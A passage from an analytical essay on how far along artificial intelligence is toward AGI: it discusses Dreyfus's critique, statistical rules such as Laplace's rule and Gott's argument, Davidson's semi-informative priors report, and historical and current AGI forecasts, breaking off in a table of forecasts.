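How well the argument holds up now depends on which of Dreyfus's claims one considers. He was wrong about the boundary. In 1997, much later than Simon had forecast, a computer of the kind Dreyfus had ruled out beat the world chess champion. Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas in *Alchemy and AI*, slides for a course at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, and judged that systems based on neural networks outperform humans in all of them except problem solving. He gives no data, and "outperform humans" is generous for translation, where the best human translators would object. The exception for problem solving is also out of date, since language models have become much better at mathematics since May 2024. Still, the list doesn't support a critic who expected little from digital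 computers in these areas.

Dreyfus was more accurate about what was wrong with the methods. He thought that game playing, problem solving and translation all depended on pattern recognition, and that recognition would not come from a programmer listing features and rules. This has held up well. Wollowski points out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions, and that language models look at the patterns in sentences. These systems learn their features from data. Dreyfus was wrong to think that this would take a different kind of computer, when it took a different kind of program and much more computing power. In 1988, in the journal *Daedalus*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described the field as two rival schools, one that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and one that took learning.

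The comparison with alchemy therefore fits symbolic AI much better than it fits the field as a whole. Even for symbolic AI it is imperfect, because the alchemists had no nuclear physics to turn to, whereas the 1955 proposal already listed neuron nets as a topic.

### Whether current methods are enough

A dispute like the one Dreyfus started now concerns large language models. LeCun calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. Like Dreyfus, he thinks a successful method won't take the field to its goal. His claim is narrower than Dreyfus's because he doesn't object to digital computers or neural networks, so the chess match doesn't refute it.

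Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, has argued the opposite. In a talk that Physics World covered, he predicted that language models will surpass human intelligence in five years, and said that their intellectual capacity is definitely growing exponentially. It is growing, but whether the growth is exponential depends on the scale, and Epoch AI's combined score has been rising in a straight line. The rate of growth also cannot settle the matter between him and LeCun, because an approach can improve exponentially and still reach a limit short of human intelligence. To settle it, someone would have to list in advance the things that human-level intelligence requires and that language models cannot learn to do, so that people could check the list. Without one, LeCun's claim is open to Papert's dilemma, since whatever the models do next, someone can say that it was not the significant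 part.

Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, takes a position between these two. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had predicted in an essay that AI would soon compress a century of scientific discovery into five or ten years. Wolf summarised the prediction as a "country of Einsteins sitting in a data center". It amazed him at first, but on a second reading much of it looked to him like wishful thinking, and he now expects that current trends alone will produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Russell and Norvig had written that AI still needed human Einsteins. Amodei expects machines to do work of that kind across the sciences, and Wolf doubts that the present kind of machine can. Yes-men could still be very useful, so Wolf can expect current methods to have large economic effects but lead to few great discoveries.

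Schwartz and LeCun can both accept step 4, because each leaves room for large advances, but they disagree about how close the field is to AGI. If Schwartz is right, AI is nearly there, and the coming advances have nothing to do with the field's youth. If LeCun is right, the method that gets there may not exist yet, and the field has spent most of its 70 years on other methods. The evidence so far supports Schwartz more strongly about the next few years than about the whole path to AGI. Learning systems have passed several limits that critics were confident about, which is a reason to expect them to pass more. But symbolic AI also had successes, textbooks and two decades of dominance, and its researchers were no less sure that they had found the right approach.

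## What elapsed time alone implies about time remaining

Schwartz and LeCun disagree because they judge language models differently. Someone with no opinion about language models still knows that people have been trying to build AGI since about 1956 without success. Statistical rules can turn that record alone into a probability of success. If AGI is the field's endpoint, the same rules also give the probability that AI is near its beginning.

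### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100 per cent, which is far too high after three days. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record before dividing, one with a sunrise and one without.

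The rule also works for something that has never happened. Suppose each year since 1956 was one attempt to build AGI. After n failures, the chance that the next year fails too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the chance that the following year also fails is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. The product of the first m of these fractions simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m), so the chance of AGI within m more years is m/(n + 1 + m).

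Davidson applied the rule from the end of 2020, when n was 64. With 16 years left until the end of 2036, the chance of AGI by then was 16/81, or 20 per cent. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, n will be 70 and ten years will remain, so the chance will be 10/81, or 12 per cent. Most of that fall comes from the shorter period. If the period were still 16 years, the chance would drop only from 20 to 18 per cent, because six more years without AGI add little to the first 64.

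The chance reaches one half when m equals n + 1. That is 71 years from the end of 2026, so the median date is in 2097.

### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same answer without dividing time into yearly attempts. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that because nothing was special about the timing of his visit, he was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's existence. There was therefore an even chance that he had come in the middle half of it. If he had come at the end of the first quarter, the Wall had three times its age left, or 24 years. If he had come at the start of the last quarter, it had a third of its age left, or two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit. He published the argument in *Nature* in 1993.

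By the same reasoning, a field that is 70 years old has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 23 to 210 years. The 95 per cent range runs from less than two years to 2,730 years, which excludes hardly any forecast that people make.

Both methods give a median estimate that the field is about halfway through its course. On Gott's reasoning, a field has a 10 per cent chance of being in the first tenth of its course, because it is equally likely to be at any point. Under Laplace's rule, AI is in its first tenth only if AGI takes more than 700 years in all, and the chance of 630 more years without AGI is 71/701, also about 10 per cent. The chance that AI is in its last tenth, with less than eight years to go, is about the same, so the field's age alone gives as much reason to think it is nearly finished as to think it has barely begun.

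Gott's reasoning gives the field a 10 per cent chance of being in the first tenth of its lifetime at any age, not just at 70. The chance was the same in 1966, when the field was ten years old, and would be the same in the year 3000 if nobody had built AGI by then. Age changes only the forecast of how many years remain, which grows in proportion to it.

The result depends on the starting date. Counting from 2012 gives a 50 per cent chance that between 5 and 42 years remain, and counting from 1943 gives 28 to 249. It also depends on whether one measures the field's lifespan in calendar years or in research work. If researcher-years grow by 11 per cent a year, the total doubles every 6.6 years. The median time remaining for someone equally likely to be at any point in the total work is then 6.6 years, compared with 70 when measured in calendar years. Gott's argument gives no reason to prefer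 either measure, and they support very different plans.

Davidson distrusts the inference that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. He imagines someone guessing that a month-old building will stand for another month, which is silly because people know that most buildings last much longer. The inference works only when something has already lasted so much longer than anyone expected that its age outweighs everything known beforehand. People disagree about whether 70 years is long for a project like AGI.

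### Lowering the chance of early success

Davidson's 2021 report keeps Laplace's method but adds some knowledge about how research usually goes. It also adds a condition to the usual definition of AGI, that the system must cost no more than a human doing the same work. The report estimates what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only how much work and compute had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI.

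Laplace's rule gives very strange forecasts when applied from the start of the field. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, points out that under the rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. By the same formula, the chance of AGI by the end of 2020 was 98 per cent. The rule's forecast of 20 per cent by 2036 comes from updating those expectations after AGI did not arrive.

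The early forecasts also depend on how one divides up time, because the rule gives the first attempt an even chance of success however long it lasts. If each month is an attempt, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 per cent. If each attempt takes two years, it falls to 83 per cent.

Davidson therefore treats Laplace's rule as one member of a family with four inputs. The start date and the definition of an attempt, which he calls a trial, determine how many failures there have been. A third input is the probability that the first trial succeeds. Laplace set this at one half, and Davidson's main change is to make it much smaller.

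The fourth input is the number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes added to the record before the count begins, like Laplace's one imaginary sunrise. It controls how fast the estimated chance of success falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 100 failures the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable and prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

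With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within m years is m/(N − 1 + n + m). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. His central choice is a first-year chance of 1/300, so N is 300 and the formula becomes m/(299 + n + m). The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, counting from the end of 2020, and 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, counting from the end of 2026.

The table applies the formula to other first-year chances, counting from 1956. Its last two columns start from the end of 2026 and assume nobody has built AGI by then.

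| Chance of AGI in the first year | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | Median years remaining | Chance that AI is in its first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 71 | 10% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8% | 119 | 16% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% | 169 | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 | 37% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 | 63% |

The last column gives the strongest support from this kind of calculation for the claim that AI is near its beginning. With a first-year chance of 1/1,000, the claim is more likely true than not. But this result assumes in advance that AGI is very hard to build, and that assumption also puts AGI centuries away. People who call AI young usually mean that great advances are coming soon, so they mean something different by "near the beginning."

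A low first-year chance also makes the starting date matter much less. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 2012 instead of 1943 raises the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026, from 11 to 40 per cent. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the same change raises it only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, because decades without success were likely from the start.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

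To choose the first-year chance, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible developments that resemble AGI in some way.

He thinks the most informative class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he assumes a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. A more optimistic reading, with a 50 per cent chance in the first fifty years, gives 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3,000 would be hard to defend, since it would give a well-funded field less than a 3 per cent chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century.

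The second class keeps the method from predicting too many breakthroughs. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and a high chance of success for each would imply that many of them would arrive. Davidson expected fewer than one in two decades, which keeps the first-year chance below 1/100. He puts little weight on the exact figure.

Another reference class consists of developments that have already transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two, and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. AGI is only one possible transformative development, so it must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind, which limits its first-year chance to at most 1/130.

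The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data but resembles AGI least. The research group AI Impacts studied how long these conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine these, and said that if he had to pick a number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". Epoch AI's guide gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 per cent, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300. A reader who entered 4 per cent as the first-year chance would get a forecast of about 15 per cent instead of 4.2.

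### Counting work instead of years

All of this treats 1957 and 2025 as equal attempts, although far more people worked on AI in 2025. Davidson rejects the alternative of counting every researcher-year as a trial. When he tried it with Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 came out at 71 per cent. It also has an odd long-run effect. In a field that grows by 11 per cent a year, the latest year always accounts for about a tenth of all the work, so the forecast chance of success in the next year settles at about 10 per cent and would remain there even after a thousand years of ever larger failed efforts.

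He therefore defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far. He uses a percentage because he assumes, as described earlier, that every doubling of total work brings a similar amount of progress. That assumption suits someone who has little idea how much work AGI will take.

He still had to set a chance of success for each trial. He reasoned that 1/300 a year was a judgement about fields in general, and took their normal growth rate to be 4.3 per cent a year. He estimated that AI has grown at about 11 per cent a year, so it has about 2.5 times as many 1 per cent increases each year as a normal field. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years.

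The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as 40. By the earlier formula, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent, which is almost double the calendar-year figure. The same calculation from the end of 2026 gives 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5 per cent. If the true growth rate is nearer the 8.8 per cent a year at which AI publications grew between 2013 and 2024, the answer is 4.4 per cent.

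For compute, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. From the ImageNet result, Davidson concluded that one doubling of all research is worth about five doublings of compute. He counted from one dollar's worth of computing at 1956 prices to GPT-3, whose training cost about $4.6 million. Cheaper computing and larger budgets together make about 59 doublings, or 193 ordinary years of attempts.

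The forecast then depends on how much larger the training runs become. He assumed that computing would get a hundred times cheaper by 2036. On that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 per cent if the budget for the largest run is $100 million, and about 13 per cent if it is $100 billion.

Developers have already nearly reached the first of these. A $100 million run at his predicted 2036 prices would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. By this count, the field took five years to go through nearly all the trials that his cautious scenario spread over 16, without producing AGI. Going from Grok 4 to his larger scenario for 2036 would take about 10 more doublings, which count as 34 ordinary years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 34/(299 + 228 + 34), or 6 per cent. Expecting fast growth in compute raises a forecast, but each failed trial lowers the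 chance that the next one will succeed.

### Brains, evolution and the effect of a deadline

Davidson combined this result with three guesses, based on biology, at how much compute AGI needs. Under one of them, there is an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much compute as a human brain does in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the brain figure, so developers have already passed the level at which this guess gives an even chance of AGI.

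Another method starts from the threshold described earlier, roughly 10²¹ operations to run and debug a brain-sized system, and assumes an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, a colleague's estimate of all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. When he averaged his two budgets, these two methods gave 12 and 17 per cent by 2036, though he took neither hypothesis literally.

The remaining method assigns an 80 per cent probability to AGI arriving before developers reach 10⁴¹ operations. It divides that probability equally among the 20 tenfold increases between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, so that each gets 4 per cent. This gave a 22 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, the highest of the group.

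In this last method, each failure makes success in the next step more likely, whereas in Laplace's rule it makes success less likely. Training runs have now used up nearly six of the 20 steps, so the next step has about a 5 per cent chance of success instead of 4. Similarly, a person waiting for a bus that must come within the hour grows more hopeful as the minutes pass, but a person who isn't sure that any bus runs on that road grows less hopeful. Davidson's main framework resembles the second case, and he warns against using it when there is a date or an amount of compute by which AGI is nearly certain. Much of the disagreement about how to read 70 years of failure is about whether such a limit exists.

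### The combined forecast

The four methods averaged 15 per cent for compute trials, 8 per cent for researcher-years and 4 per cent for calendar years. Davidson then gave each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He updated these weights on the evidence. If one rule had given a 50 per cent chance of no AGI by 2020 and another had given 25 per cent, the absence of AGI by 2020 would double the first rule's weight relative to the second.

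His central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. His low estimate was 1 per cent by 2036 and 5 per cent by 2100, and his high estimate was 18 and 35 per cent. The low estimate assumes a first-year chance of 1/1,000, uses no compute trials, and puts a 20 per cent initial weight on impossibility. The high estimate assumes a first-year chance of 1/100, relies mainly on researcher-years and compute, and mostly counts from about 2000, when he thinks computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. He called both estimates extreme because each is cautious or aggressive about several inputs at once.

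Among people who allow that AGI may be impossible, those who expected it soon should now be more pessimistic than those who did not. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent probability to AGI being impossible and 80 per cent to Laplace's rule. Under the rule, AGI was almost certain to arrive by 2020, so its absence raises the probability of impossibility to 94 per cent and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 1 per cent. If the first-year chance is set at 1/100 instead, the probability of impossibility rises only to 29 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 per cent.

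Davidson also calculated that his central figure would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. By his definition, nobody seems to have done so, although people disagree about which systems count as AGI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, warns on the report's page that some of the content may be outdated, and the compute assumptions certainly are.

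### Objections and replies

The easiest objection to the basic model is that it gives the first year the highest chance of success, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957. A project with many parts has almost no chance of being finished at first and a better one later. Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and tested a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of finishing all of them within a century at 25 per cent. Requiring several achievements moved probability from the early years to later ones, so the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

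That reply works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements remain. The model assumes only that at least one is missing, so there could be exactly one. Davidson's appendix calculates that even if each missing part follows Laplace's generous rule, with a 20 per cent chance of completion by 2036, three independent missing parts have a joint chance of only 0.8 per cent. So a person who can name three unsolved and unrelated problems should not rely on the 8 per cent estimate. It is hard to show that the problems are unrelated, though, because the same advance in learning methods might solve all three.

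Another objection is that the first-year chance is a guess, as Davidson acknowledged. He called all four of his arguments for it fairly weak, thought a reasonable person's figure could be at least three times higher or lower, and identified it as the input that matters most. Epoch AI also considers the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the framework. Davidson's defence is that the guess at least shows where a pessimistic forecast comes from. With a first-year chance of 1/1,000, the chance of AGI within the next 16 years was about 1.6 per cent before anyone started and 1.5 per cent after 64 years of failure. Someone who holds that view is pessimistic almost entirely because they expected AGI to take centuries, rather than because of the field's disappointments.

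This weakens the common argument that AGI won't happen soon because people have tried for 70 years and failed. Davidson also counted attempts from 5000 BC, weighting each year by how much technological progress it brought. This added only about 140 trials before 1956 and lowered the chance at 1/300 from 4.2 to 3.1 per cent. Long failure is therefore a poor reason to put the chance close to zero, though it is a good reason to doubt a forecast of near certainty.

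Davidson also considers whether the method would work for any fantasy, such as turning lead into gold, and argues that the inputs would differ. Alchemists began centuries earlier, few people now work on the problem, and one would start with a higher probability that the goal is impossible, whereas human brains show that general intelligence can exist. These adjustments are sensible, but they rely on knowledge about alchemy and brains, so the method gives sensible answers only to people who already know a good deal about the subject. Davidson hadn't tested the method on past technologies, but suggested collecting those that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well it would have predicted them.

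Three sets of academic reviewers commented on the report. The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and make readers search for them. The contrast is especially relevant to the compute forecasts, which depend on the choice of a one-dollar starting point, the exchange rate between research and compute, and two guesses about budgets in 2036. A reader who sees only the headline figure of 8 per cent will miss these assumptions.

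Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin one knows nothing about both get a 50 per cent chance of heads, although one is much surer of the first figure. The reviewer accepted that weighting several rules partly deals with this. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 per cent is more informative than his central figure for the same reason, and he wrote that precision beyond one significant figure wasn't meaningful.

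The most serious objection is that the report leaves out everything that AI systems can do. Davidson did this deliberately because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He thought the obvious adjustment in 2021 was to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, since the systems of the time were nowhere near it. He expected expert surveys, and a colleague's estimate of the compute that AGI would need, to raise the probability.

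In 2026 the evidence Davidson left out is much stronger, and it is harder to argue that it should lower the estimated probability of AGI. Someone in isolation since 1956 would have heard about 70 years of failure to build AGI, but nothing about programs that hold conversations, write code and solve difficult mathematical problems. Davidson wrote that his method isn't useful when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come and how fast they are progressing, as engineers could with the number of transistors on a chip. There is no agreed measure like that for AGI, so forecasters have to use judgement to estimate how far away it is.

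## Where forecasts have placed AI on its course

Before the field had a name, people were already forecasting when machines would match human intelligence. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so anyone can check those forecasts. A forecast whose date is still in the future implies how much of the field's course is complete.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy and his colleagues said they expected a carefully selected group to make a significant advance on at least one of their topics in a single summer. McCarthy had heard about Defense Department workshops and thought that enough smart people could make substantial progress in that time. In 2007 he told the Computer History Museum that this had been "very much over optimistic". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*,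 put Dartmouth first among the five predictions they analysed, ahead of Dreyfus's criticism of the field.

In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years a program would fool an average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. No program had done so by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which interrogators talked for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human persona. The interrogators took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time, so it passed Turing's threshold about 25 years later than he had forecast.

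In 1958 Simon and Newell wrote that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in the visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They gave no date, so nobody can say when the forecast failed. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT quoted it 25 years later in The New York Review of Books, in a review of a book about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build, within a decade, machines that could reason, make judgements and understand speech. He thought computers had become much better at handling written language, but called Simon and Newell's ambition as absurd as it had been in 1958. He expected the Japanese project to produce some remarkable hardware but nothing radically ahead of American designs. The project ended in the early 1990s without producing the machines its promoters had described.

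Haigh quotes Simon as predicting in 1960 that in "much less than twenty-five years", so by 1985 at the latest, people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. Simon also expected machines to duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within ten years, by 1970. In 1985 the most advanced commercial AI was still the expert system.

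By then the companies selling expert systems were making large claims of their own. In *The State of the Art*, Johnson (1984) described that year's convention of the American AI association in Austin, Texas. One company announced in its brochure for a programming tool that artificial intelligence had "finally come of age", a common refrain there, and a competitor claimed in its own brochure, "We've built a better brain". McCarthy, who had named the field, sat among the exhibits looking unimpressed. He thought an artificial mind was perhaps decades or a century away. Progress had been slower than he had hoped, he said, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". He acknowledged that somebody might have a brilliant idea any day, but thought he was more likely to be at the beginning of a long, slow progression.

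McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" at that convention. In his worst case, according to the transcript published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a large American military programme, Japan's Fifth Generation project and every AI startup would all fail within five years. He added that he did not think this was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". Haigh writes that it had all happened by 1989. That is a little too strong, since the Japanese project was still running, but McDermott's scenario came close to what happened. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its low point around 1999, according to Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*.

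Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the same panel that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, and he now doubted that he could do them in fifty, because he kept finding out why the problems were hard.

Schank also predicted how the boom would end. Large companies were staffing their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He thought that when the groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, who controlled much of the research money. Ron Ohlander, who represented the department's research agency on the panel, thought government funding would probably continue.

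### Predictions of AI in about twenty years

Haigh wrote on the page for his *AI History Project* that the AI revolution was always a decade away, summing up how people talked rather than counting their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, did the counting with a database of 257 predictions since 1950, collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a human's, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the 50 per cent year if the predictor gave probabilities. If a prediction was only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged.

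The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. But 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

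Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but this was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that their published spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded the basis of each prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, so some people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

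Armstrong then recounted the predictions by type of predictor. Among researchers working on AGI, 54 per cent expected AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47 per cent of futurists, 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 36 per cent of predictions fell in that range, and 22 per cent were for more than 75 years ahead. He called the data "incredibly sparse". The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years seems to be real, but most predictions do not fit it. The database also probably overstates how common the habit is, since someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to publish than someone who expects it in two hundred.

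Armstrong and Sotala also found a similar pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed. This was partly inevitable, because a list of failures can contain only fairly short forecasts. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not have failed by 2012. The failures also prove little, because until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, however good the forecaster's reasons were.

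Armstrong and Sotala's better argument for distrusting the dates is that experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. They also distinguished progress that comes from hard work and money, which they called grind, from progress that needs a new insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem.

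One of Armstrong and Sotala's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". In November 2026 the AI blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. Their proof is in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step, and the first version ran to 17.4 million lines. If the proof holds, the problem had already been open for 153 of its eventual 167 years, or 92 per cent, when Armstrong and Sotala wrote about it, and they could not have told this from its age.

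### What forecasters expect now

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises them. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50 per cent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

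The wait that researchers expect has therefore shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If their predicted date had stayed the same, the wait would have shrunk by only eight years. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A wait of 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be very common, but these researchers used to give much longer estimates, rather than always saying twenty years.

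When asked about jobs instead of tasks, the same researchers put the 50 per cent point for the automation of all occupations at 2098, 56 years after their 2042 date for tasks. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since a job consists of tasks. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the wording probably contribute. The date for occupations has also been moving closer, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in this survey.

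The sample has limits too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at such venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting for predictions precise enough to score later. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050 and the forecasters'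 was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Half of an 80 per cent chance is 40 per cent, so the experts were giving AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Their unconditional median must be later. (The combination is rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave much earlier dates. In July 2026 they expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the first general one in October 2032. The earlier milestone requires a single system that can hold a humanlike conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics test and learn an old video game. The later one also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile interrogators and be able to direct a robot that assembles a model car from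 instructions. Neither milestone requires a system to do every professional's job, which explains part of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has the shortest timelines and revises them often. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid improvement in which AI builds better AI, from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 in the story because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

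In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) placed full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. He had considered the original 2027 date close to fortune-telling.

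Forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the timelines slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

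The November change followed a report by METR researchers who had worked inside Anthropic. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought it late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warned against any plan that works only if it comes in 2027 or only if it doesn't. He also pointed out that with exponential growth, a small change in the rate can change the date a lot. That helps to explain how one group could move its forecast from 2027 to 2031 and back in under two years.

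Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22.3 per cent said AGI exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five.

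In the same poll, 52.4 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 per cent thought AGI was here or at most five years away, at least 18 per cent held both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon, or believe it has happened. The poll is small, and people who answer an online questionnaire about AI may not be typical, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

### How much of the course is complete

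Under each forecast, the share of the course completed is the 70 years since 1956 divided by the number of years from 1956 to the forecast date. If AGI comes in 2042, the course is 86 years long and 70/86, or 81 per cent, is complete. Each forecast date in the table is a median, so the resulting share is a median too. Someone who sees an even chance of AGI by 2042 also sees an even chance that the field is at least 81 per cent of the way there.

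The last column measures the course by research work done instead of years. It assumes that research effort keeps growing by 11 per cent a year, the estimate for AI researchers used earlier. The total work done would then grow at the same rate, so by 2042 it would be 1.11¹⁶, or about 5.3, times what it is now.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Years completed | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | 97% | 81% |
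| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 | 97% | 81% |
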